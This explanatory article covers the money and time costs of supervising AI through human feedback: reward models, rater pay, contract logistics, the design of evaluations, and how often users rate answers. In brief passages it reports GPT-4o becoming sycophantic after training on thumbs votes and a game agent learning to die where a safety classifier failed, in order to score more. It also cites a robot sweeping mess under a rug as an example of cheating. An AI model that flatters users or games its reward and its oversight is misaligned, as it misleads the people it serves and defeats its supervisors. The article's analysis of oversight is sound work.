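# The cost of supervising AI through direct human feedback

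## What direct feedback is and who pays for it

Direct human feedback is a way of training and supervising AI systems in which people judge what a system produces or proposes to do. They may rate an answer, choose between two answers, correct a mistake or give permission for an action. Developers use these judgements to shape how a system behaves and to stop individual mistakes. They use people because much of what they want from a system, such as a kind tone or a clear explanation, has no right answer that a program could check. Developers trained ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude partly with one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But each judgement takes time, and an AI system produces far more than people can read.

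An online shop might use an assistant that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. Before release, the assistant's developer pays people to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. After release, customers can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under any answer. Before a refund goes out, a member of the shop's staff, the operator, has to click "allow" or "refuse".

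Raters are people the developer pays to give feedback, as distinct from users of the product. In a preference comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Users sometimes do this too, when a product shows them two answers side by side. The request to allow or refuse the refund is an approval prompt. All of these yield explicit feedback, a judgement that a person gives on request or by choice. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the developer infers from what people do anyway, as when a customer rephrases a question or gives up and leaves. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between ratings and corrections, which are explicit, and clicks, skips and time spent, which are implicit. It defines feedback as information that comes after a system has acted. An approval prompt does not quite fit that definition, since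 the operator judges an action that has not happened yet, but it takes a person's attention just as a rating does.

Developers mix these sources. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in the passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, says the company hires workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic also says on its Transparency Hub that training data for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports. In a 2025 post about an update that went wrong, OpenAI said it tested new models on a small number of users and looked at a combination of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

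Developers use raters' choices to train the policy, the standard name for the model or agent being trained. But a decision to approve or block a refund may leave the policy unchanged. It applies only to that refund, and the next one needs another click.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The obvious way to train on human judgement is to have a person score everything the policy does. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead trained a second model to predict the person's judgements.

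1. The policy writes two answers to each of a large set of prompts.
2. Raters pick the better answer in each pair.
3. A reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a score, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.
4. The policy answers many new prompts, the reward model scores every answer, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with high scores.

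People make judgments only in step 2. Step 4 costs only computing, so a limited number of comparisons can guide the policy's training on a much larger number of outputs.

Step 3 needs a rule for turning choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

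P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. The penalty in training is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the model's scores to keep the total penalty low over thousands of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

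To allow for error, they also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and keeps any prediction from rising above 95%, however wide the gap in scores.

Raters compare answers instead of marking them out of ten because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, adds that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. He says almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps ratings as supplementary data. A thumbs-up doesn't fit the formula directly because it judges one answer without comparing it to another, though methods exist for training on such single votes.

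The reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's own taste into one number, and the policy then trains hard against that number. Collecting more comparisons doesn't fully remove this weakness. Lambert calls the reward model a "moving, noisy proxy". Its score for an answer that nobody has read is a guess about what a person would have said.

### Expensive, intrusive, counterproductive

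People who complain about the cost of human feedback can mean quite different things by it, and the costs land on different people.

Developers pay for direct human feedback, and raters spend hours giving it. By Lambert's account, a typical contract for human data runs to about $500,000. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) treat the raters' labour as a "query cost" that a learning system should take into account each time it asks for a judgement. They open with a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but having doctors evaluate the outcome costs £5,000 for each additional patient, so at some point another evaluation isn't worth the money. Their query cost is a single fixed number, but in a product with real users it is better to count everything a question uses up, including time and goodwill.

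The complaint that requests for feedback are intrusive is about goodwill, and here the burden falls on users and operators. Chris Olah, one of the researchers who framed the problem for machine learning, introduced that work in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). He wrote that a system that gets feedback as it performs a task must use it efficiently "because asking too often would be annoying". Sharma and colleagues report that psychologists model the decision to give feedback as a trade-off, in which people go into detail only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the mental effort, time and social awkwardness. They seem to decide against it most of the time. In a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that the same paper cites, 38,992 (3.89%) contained any feedback. That figure doesn't show that the other users felt pestered. Some had nothing to complain about,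 and Sharma and colleagues found other barriers in their interviews, such as the difficulty of checking whether an answer is right.

Implicit feedback avoids interrupting people, but the developer has to record and study what they do, which some will mind more than a pop-up. Operators can easily supervise an agent through approval prompts if it issues one refund a day, but not if it takes hundreds of small actions an hour.

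Feedback can also be counterproductive. People who have judged too many outputs may become careless, so asking them more questions can produce worse answers. Sincere answers may also train the wrong behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward signal. The model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. This affected everyone who used it, including people who had never voted, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not blame the votes alone; it suspected a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial.

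A remedy for one complaint can easily make another worse. A developer who replaces paid raters with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons spends less, but users now do the work unpaid, and the judgements come only from those who choose to give them. Paying raters more doesn't help an operator who has a queue of approval prompts to answer.

### Early work on scarce feedback, 2009 to 2017

Researchers were trying to get more out of less human judgement well before chat assistants existed. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, published TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A trainer watched a program play Tetris and pressed one key to approve of a move and another to disapprove. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes how the program fitted a model of these key presses and then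 chose the move that the model predicted the trainer would like best. This model was a forerunner of the reward model, but the program chose moves using only the predicted next key press, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer had already considered each move's long-term effects.

Agents learned quickly from direct feedback. Knox and Stone's instructions to trainers set aside about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the real session. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. The best programs that learned without a trainer cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

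TAMER learned nothing from silence, because a trainer who pressed no key might be inattentive or might have left. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game of Tetris, saying they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. Stopping was harmless there because a quarter of an hour of training was enough, but it would have been harmful in a task that takes thousands of hours to learn.

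*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) asked how to ensure safe behaviour when the true objective is too expensive to evaluate often, and named this problem scalable oversight. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. The ideal measure of its work would be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the designer relies on signs that are easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. They suggested combining a few detailed evaluations with many easy checks and having the system learn when the easy checks can be trusted. They thought this might also discourage cheating, because a robot that sweeps a mess under the rug would lose its best guide to how the detailed evaluation will turn out. They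 also noted that an agent may take too many exploratory actions for people to approve, or take them too fast. The paper was a research agenda that proposed experiments but reported no results.

"Scalable oversight" has since acquired a second meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still gives both definitions. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats both as sources of one problem: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour is hard to evaluate however much is spent. A forum post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that cost is the more central of the two, because people could understand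 almost any single action if they spent long enough on it, but they can't spend that long on each. Someone pricing a feedback scheme needs the older, economic sense of the term.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had raters watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and say which they preferred. Raters typically took three to five seconds to answer. Each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In a driving game called Enduro, the researchers themselves made about 1,300 comparisons to teach the agent to keep level with other cars, over 4 million frames of play. On the simulated robots, training with 700 comparisons came close to matching training on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, and on Q*bert the agent trained on real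 human feedback never got past the first level. For a run with 5,000 comparisons, the researchers estimated that labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing about $25. Because these costs were so close, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further.

That "less than 1%" comes from games and simulated robots, and it isn't a suitable target for a language assistant. In the same experiments, when the comparisons came only from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. The reward model had learned to judge the clumsy early play and had no feedback on what came later. Feedback on the outputs of the current model, or a closely related one, is now called on-policy data. Because training needs this data, a developer has to keep paying for new judgements as the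 model changes.

### Why not simply ask less?

All of these methods save human effort by replacing human judgements with predictions, but those judgements are the closest available evidence of what people want. Amodei and colleagues write that signals that are easier to obtain "don't perfectly track what we care about". People's judgements are sometimes a better guide than the official measure. In a separate test on Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent they trained beat a comparable one trained on the game's own score. Sharma and colleagues also caution against relying on synthetic feedback, which includes the verdicts of AI judges (language models that score outputs in place of people). They argue that it can't fully capture the context and the range of cultural perspectives that people bring.

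The argument is strong, but it doesn't make every human click valuable. Lambert points out that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed, so a stored comparison may not match what the same rater would say a month later. And a rater who spends four seconds on a pair of clips is already a rough substitute for the user who inspects the office for hours. The direct feedback that developers collect is therefore also a compromise, though it contains more human judgement than the alternatives.

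A designer can easily overlook the losses from not asking for feedback, because they never appear on a bill. In the model Schulze and Evans use, an agent that declines to pay for feedback on an action doesn't learn how good the action was, but the result still counts towards its total reward. Likewise, the shop that drops its approval prompt saves the operator's time on every refund but still pays for the wrong ones.

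## Working out what human feedback costs in money and time

The cost of asking, unlike the cost of not asking, does appear on a bill, and most of that bill is multiplication. Take a developer buying preference comparisons, where one item is a pair of answers to the same prompt:

Cost of one round = items × raters per item × (minutes per judgement ÷ 60) × hourly pay × overhead

Cost per usable item = cost of one round ÷ (items × (1 − share discarded))

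Total cost = cost of one round × number of rounds

Overhead is a multiplier on rater pay, so at 1.5 the developer pays $1.50 for each dollar a rater receives. The developer needs further rounds of feedback when the model has changed so much that the old judgements no longer apply to it.

For illustration, a developer might want 50,000 comparisons, each judged by 3 raters, at 5 minutes per judgement and $30 an hour, ignoring overhead for now. The 150,000 judgements would take 12,500 hours and cost $375,000, or $7.50 per comparison. If the developer discarded a fifth of the comparisons as unusable, the remaining 40,000 would have cost about $9.40 each. Five rounds of this size, one for each new version of the model, would cost about $1.9 million.

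The time required matters separately from the money. Completing 12,500 hours of work in six weeks takes about 52 people working full time. Finishing in one week would take more than 300, all of whom would have to learn the instructions first. Longer shifts don't solve this, because tired raters make worse judgments.

The number of minutes per judgement varies more than any other term. The clip comparisons in the 2017 Atari experiments cost less than a cent each, while a five-minute comparison at $30 an hour costs $2.50. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about data workers, describes a project with much longer tasks. Hundreds of people wrote sample questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer good. Each task took several hours, and then somebody else reviewed it. One of these workers had first seen such jobs advertised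 at $45 an hour and up, and at that rate a three-hour task costs $135 before the review. However, the developer can use the list to grade every later answer to that question, so the $135 pays for more than one judgement.

### What an hour costs

Specialists cost more than $30 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, lists the rates recruiters were advertising in October 2026: $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. The 12,500 hours in the example would cost $1.5 million at the top engineers' rate and $5 million at the attorneys' rate.

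Few schemes need experts for every comparison, but even a small expert share can account for much of the cost. If 5% of the 50,000 comparisons need attorneys and ordinary raters handle the rest, the attorneys cost $250,000, about 41% of the total, and the other raters cost about $356,000. It is worth sorting the prompts by the expertise they need before asking for a quote.

Advertised pay is also less than the developer spends. Mercor, which recruits professionals for this work, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. This figure comes from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a financial document that The Information had seen. It implies an overhead multiplier of about 1.5. If the $30 in the example is what raters receive, the developer pays $45, and one round costs $562,500 instead of $375,000. Mercor expects its gross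 margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% in 2027. It attributes this partly to changes in what it sells, so the forecast doesn't show how much its markup on raters' pay will rise.

A developer can hire raters directly to avoid paying a supplier's margin. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI is building an in-house human data team partly for this reason. The developer must still pay people to recruit the raters, write their instructions and check their work.

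Figures for the laboratories' total spending are rougher. By 茄子's account, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it, or roughly $560 million, from companies that build foundation models. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reports the company's own figure of $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. The two figures are compatible because the larger one projects June, a strong month, over a whole year. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Scale AI, once one of the laboratories' largest suppliers, had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, and that its rival Surge was earning close to $1 billion a year by January 2026. They believe OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic and many other laboratories do.

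These sums cover written answers, grading criteria and other training material as well as ratings, so the price of a comparison cannot be worked out from them. They show that the large laboratories still buy a great deal of human judgement, even though an AI judge can label an answer for far less.

### What happens during a contract

The $500,000 contract mentioned earlier is small for this market. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Lambert, describes how such a purchase works. The buyer and supplier first agree on long instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. The supplier then delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers must book work in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, weeks ahead, and a new customer without a famous name or a large budget may have to wait.

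Buyers use the first weeks for calibration and expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. They hope the data will improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team without a working training pipeline can't tell the supplier what is wrong in time to fix it, while deliveries continue. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model, which he calls "the cost of doing business".

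The share discarded is therefore an average of a rate that changes over time. Suppose the example's 50,000 items arrive in six equal weekly batches, and the developer discards half of the first, 30% of the second and 10% of each of the others. The average is still one-fifth, but a usable item costs $15 in the first week and $8.33 from the third week on. Someone who judges the scheme by a two-week trial will calculate a price of $12.50 per usable item and may give up on it, although the full purchase would have averaged $9.40.

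With overhead at 1.5, each usable item in the example costs about $14, so $500,000 buys about 35,600. Buyers should also allow for disputes, since Lambert reports that some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Lambert also notes that the standard terms often forbid buyers to publish what they make with the data.

Interruptions can raise the discard rate again. The worker in 凤凰网's feature had been on her project for two days when it paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. If a developer later restarts a project with new people, those people have to go through calibration too.

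### Judgements that go out of date

The formula's last term, the number of rounds, is there because of the need for on-policy data. Lambert concedes that the need for fresh data "is not well documented". He cites research in which such data worked better than public collections of answers from many different models. He also cites technical reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude, which describe several stages of training on human feedback. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

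Fourteen rounds at $375,000 each would cost $5.25 million, but the rounds don't all have to be full-sized. The developer in the example could split the original 50,000 comparisons into five rounds of 10,000. The raters' pay would still total $375,000, and every version of the model would get some fresh feedback. Each round also requires fixed work, such as revising the instructions and recalibrating the raters. If that work costs $20,000 per round, the same 50,000 comparisons would cost $475,000 in five rounds or $655,000 in fourteen. Both totals are far less than the cost of buying 50,000 comparisons every round, though each version of the model gets fewer comparisons.

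Other kinds of data stay useful for longer. Lambert explains that human-written example answers don't have to be on-policy, because developers train the base model on them directly, before any comparisons come in. Kourabi and Patel say laboratories also reuse simulated websites, where agents practise clicking and typing, for later models. They put the price of one at about $20,000. A developer choosing between a simulated website and another batch of comparisons should consider how many versions of the model each will serve.

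### More items or more raters?

Using three raters instead of one triples the cost. How much accuracy this adds depends on how often raters are wrong. If each rater independently picks the answer most people would prefer 75% of the time, a majority of three picks it 84% of the time and a majority of five 90%. The developer could instead have spent the $7.50 for three raters on having three different pairs judged once each. The extra raters add even less accuracy when they all share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, because they then make the same mistakes.

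The best evidence on this choice comes from evaluation, which tests whether one model is better than another. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google Research article, Korn and Welty (2026) argue that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. They also found that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the evaluator divides them well. At $2.50 each, those ratings would cost $2,500, which is very little compared with the cost of training data.

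In *Forest vs Tree*, the research behind the article, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation. They fitted a statistical model to the answers in datasets where several people had judged each item, then used it to generate ratings for two imaginary AI models, one that matched the human raters and one with added noise. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500 to see when a standard significance test could tell the two models apart.

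The number of ratings needed depended on the measure. One measure was how often a model's majority answer matched the human majority. Another compared the whole spread of answers, so a 60–40 split counted differently from a 95–5 split. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that worked at one noise level, with the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result.

| What people judged | Matching the majority | Matching the spread |
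|---|---|---|
| Whether comments were toxic | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Whether chatbot conversations were safe | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Whether texts were offensive, across 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

A developer who only wants to know which answer most people prefer should usually pay to have more items rated rather than add raters per item, but measuring how divided people are requires many raters on each item.

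The right-hand column needs some care, however, because a thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight comments. That is enough in the simulation because the worse model is noisier on every item. A real shop assistant might handle refunds badly and delivery questions well, and a test with eight prompts could easily miss the problem. Using 120 raters per item gave the clearest sign that a difference existed, but for these three datasets, five to seven raters gave the most precise estimate of its size. Pandita and colleagues say their laboratory could not afford to collect new ratings to check the results.

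*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice, and recommends spending on more items rather than repeat ratings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. These findings seem to conflict, but the first paper compared only one rating per item with two. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, when the difference between models was small, the test for spread got worse as raters per item rose to about ten and improved only after that. Paying for a second rater per item can therefore be a poor use of money even where paying for fifty is a good one.

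These costs all rise when the same people judge many items. A strict rater tends to be strict on every item, so twenty ratings from one person carry less information than twenty from different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real ratings. In the toxicity data, the same raters had judged comments in batches of 20. When the simulation accounted for those batches, the ratings needed for the majority measure rose from 500 to 2,500. (The starting figure is lower than in the table because the method is different.) Developers can reduce this effect by spreading the work over more people. They should also keep an anonymous identifier for each rater, because this calculation can't be done without one.

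A finer rating scale can also reduce the number of raters needed, but only with a suitable way of combining their answers. For *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They then tried to predict how half the group had answered from the answers of a few people in the other half, using either an average adjusted towards a prior guess or a trained model. The trained model barely helped with yes-or-no answers, but it matched the average with about 44% fewer people on a five-point scale and about 54% fewer on the 11-point scale.

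The simple average wastes information. It estimates the share of people who would rate an answer 2 or less out of 5 by counting how many of the sampled people did, so a 3 and a 5 count the same. A trained model can use the difference. For an evaluation with 25 raters per item at $2.50 a judgement, a 44% saving would mean 14 raters and $35 an item instead of $62.50. The developer first needs some items that many people have rated, to train the prediction model on, and results for attitudes in one country may not carry over to ratings of a chatbot's answers.

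Developers often don't use the extra detail from a finer rating scale when they train reward models. Some early projects asked raters to mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one of two answers, but Lambert notes that they then reduced each rating to a choice between the two. If raters take longer to answer on a finer scale, a developer who does this pays for detail it doesn't use.

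### Judging every step

So far each judgement has covered a whole answer. An agent that handles a customer's complaint may take hundreds of small steps, such as looking up an order or drafting a message, and a rater who sees only the result can't easily tell which step went wrong. Judging each step solves this problem but costs more. If a task has 200 steps and each takes 30 seconds to judge, the rater needs 100 minutes, which costs $50 at $30 an hour. That is twenty times the cost of a five-minute judgement of the outcome. Judging 50,000 tasks this way, with one rater per task, costs $2.5 million.

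The price per task is a better basis for comparison than the price per label, because 25 cents per step label can make the scheme look cheap. A rater who stops at the first mistake saves some of the money. If the mistake comes at step 50, the task takes 25 minutes. PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, is the largest well-known early collection of this kind, with about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. At 30 seconds and 25 cents a label, that many would take about 6,700 hours and cost $200,000.

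Step-by-step supervision becomes much more expensive when its purpose is to catch rare and serious mistakes. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent learn Atari games and block any action that would lead to a "catastrophe", which in Pong meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. They estimated the human time as

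human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the classifier needed 120 examples of catastrophes, so collecting them took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, catastrophes fell to about one in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with such an agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimated at least a year.

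A better agent can be more expensive to supervise, because people have to watch more good actions to find each bad one. If one in 100 of the shop's proposed refunds is wrong and the operator takes 30 seconds to check each proposal, finding 120 wrong ones takes 100 hours, or $3,000 at $30 an hour. If the assistant improves until only one in 1,000 is wrong, finding 120 takes 1,000 hours and costs $30,000.

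Saunders and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this figure. One is to call on the person only near danger, which requires a reliable way to choose when to ask. Another is to make the agent seek out catastrophes early. The shop could stage fraudulent refund requests in a test system. If one proposal in ten were wrong there, collecting 120 examples would take ten hours. But staged mistakes may not resemble the ones that matter later. In the game Road Runner, the agent learned after 16 million frames to get itself killed in a corner of the screen where the classifier failed to stop it. It did this because dying at the right moment let it replay an easy level for more points.

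The researchers looked for labelling errors in the 20,000 frames they had used to train that classifier. They spent 20 minutes correcting the ones they found and retrained the classifier, and the agent's death rate fell to a twentieth of its previous level.

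## Asking users to rate: interruption, silence and who answers

Unlike a paid rater, a customer who sees a thumbs-up button under a reply gets nothing for pressing it, and usually doesn't.

### How often people answer

Published response rates differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks in which 372 people used Cider Chat, a programming assistant, and could press a thumb button under any reply. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers thirteen weeks of likes and dislikes on an AI reviewer's comments about papers. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead used GPT-4 to search people's conversations with ChatGPT for feedback in words, such as "thank you" or "revise it".

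| Source | What counts as feedback | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| *Reading Between the Lines* | A thumb on a reply | 0.6% of about 36,000 turns |
| *Reading Between the Lines* | A thumb anywhere in a conversation | 2% of about 6,300 conversations |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | A like or dislike on a comment | 2.5% of 27,587 comments |
| Shi and colleagues | Words of satisfaction or dissatisfaction | 12.8% of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn |

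Sharma and colleagues give a much lower figure for WildFeedback, the 3.89% of about a million conversations mentioned earlier. Including conversations that end after one answer lowers the rate, because the user sends no later message that could contain feedback. But the two counts also differ in how many conversations contained feedback (38,992 against about 19,000), so it is safer to say the rate is between 4% and 13%.

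Even that range depends on how strictly someone reads the messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports 227 pieces of feedback in 74 conversations where earlier annotators had marked about half as many. GPT-4's labels are uncertain too. Its agreement with human annotators about dissatisfaction had a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

Explicit dislikes seem to be much rarer than complaints in words. Users disliked 1.0% of the AI reviewer's comments, while about 9% of the multi-turn ChatGPT conversations contained an expression of dissatisfaction. The comparison is rough because the products and the units differ.

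People who have agreed to give feedback can respond at a high rate. In the trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), the organisers asked participants to report on each analysis they finished, and received 96 reports for 111 conversations. This suggests a response rate of 86%, but the true rate may have been higher because one analysis could take several conversations.

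### Why most people don't bother

Requests for ratings interrupt people. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) gives this as the reason search engines receive so few explicit ratings, but offers no measurement. Whether people expect anything in return also matters. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of social media apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. These users pressed "Not interested" and gave other explicit feedback mainly to change their own feeds. Rating a chatbot's reply with a thumbs up or down usually has no effect that the user can see.

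Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people for half an hour each to find out what else gets in the way of feedback. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding or research. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, mostly asked everyday questions. When an answer went wrong, people seldom explained the problem. They repeated the request, started a new chat, tried another chatbot or finished the job themselves. One admitted to reprompting "out of sheer laziness". Some of the less experienced users hadn't known that they could give feedback, and one pointed out that ChatGPT had never asked for any.

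The researchers sorted these difficulties into four barriers. In the first, common ground, the chatbot drifts from the task, and the user restarts the chat and loses all the context. The second, verifiability, is the difficulty of checking an answer, which leads people to skim it or accept it unchecked. The third, communication, is the trouble people have describing a fault, which is worse when the chatbot never asks what they mean. The fourth, informativeness, concerns how much each side says. The chatbot leaves things out or makes changes nobody wanted, and the user replies with little more than "try again".

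All of this is about feedback that would improve the user's current answer. Someone who won't explain a fault to get a better answer is unlikely to explain it to improve a later model.

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat program that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o without any retraining. It added seven aids, although the paper's introduction counts six:

- comments and highlights that users attach to a particular passage
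- undo and redo buttons
- a panel in which the model asks short questions until a vague complaint becomes specific
- one-tap buttons for instructions that people often repeat
- suggestions for improving a message before the user sends it
- an explanation, on request, of how the model interpreted the feedback
- a side-by-side view of alternative answers

Twenty people each did two writing tasks, one in FeedbackGPT and one in ordinary ChatGPT, and spent at least 20 minutes on each. The tasks, such as a fellowship application, drew on personal experience, so the model could not do them well without the participant's help. The researchers coded the messages in which participants evaluated, corrected or guided the output. Participants also rated each system on a five-point scale.

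| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Messages that were specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Messages with clear wording | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of a message, in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Participants' rating of their productivity | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Participants' rating of the output | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The gains in goal references, specificity and length were statistically significant, but the gain in clarity was not. People still sent messages such as "Need one more version". They found it easier to give feedback in FeedbackGPT, but did not rate the results or their own productivity significantly higher. Nine of the 20 felt they still carried the burden of finding the right feedback.

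Longer messages aren't necessarily better, and some of the extra length may be quotation, because the program added each highlighted passage to the user's message. Participants had all seven aids at once, so the test can't show which ones helped. They came largely from technology companies and universities and had volunteered to spend an hour on the test. The experiment gives good reason to think that better tools improve feedback from people who already give it, but it did not measure whether silent users would start giving feedback.

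### What asking does to satisfaction

In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 1,508 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to six recommendation algorithms and followed them for at least a month. They did not vary how often the site asked for ratings, so the field experiment did not test whether frequent requests for feedback annoy users, though later papers cite it as evidence that they do.

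One algorithm predicted the star rating a user would give a film, and another predicted whether the user would act on a recommendation by opening the film's details, adding it to a wishlist or rating it highly. People with the action-based algorithm viewed about 73 pages of further recommendations in a month, compared with 42 for people with the rating-based one. They responded well to something on the front page in 14.7% of views, compared with 7.4%, but they also gave a low rating or clicked "not interested" more often, in 5.2% of views compared with 2.0%. Average satisfaction did not differ significantly between the action-based algorithm (3.03) and the rating-based one (2.89). People who browsed more tended to be less satisfied, so the extra browsing was not clearly a good sign.

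Both groups could rate films as often as they liked, so these results can't show whether asking for ratings helps or harms satisfaction. How the researchers ran their own survey is more informative. They began with a banner but switched to a pop-up because too few people answered. Each person saw the pop-up at most twice, three minutes after joining and again a week later. The researchers didn't report whether it bothered anyone.

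The participants also rated films 92,289 times, or about 61 times each, on a site that uses ratings to choose what to recommend. People will evidently give a lot of explicit feedback when it is part of what they came to do.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, tried to make the interruption as small as possible. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a single question at the bottom of the screen, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can click "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" while the video keeps playing. The question appears only after they have watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that they have something to judge.

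Because even this interrupts people, the platform shows the question in only about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of the questions they see. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers.

Kuaishou uses a model so that a few questionnaire answers can affect the ranking of videos that nobody was asked about. Its ranking system learns mostly from clicks and watch time, which are so plentiful that they would outweigh the answers. Li and colleagues therefore added a separate set of parameters that learns only from the questionnaire and predicts which of two videos a user would find more satisfying. The main ranking model takes what these parameters learn as an extra input, and training also pushes it towards the preferences in the answers. Some earlier systems instead predicted the missing answers and trained on the predictions.

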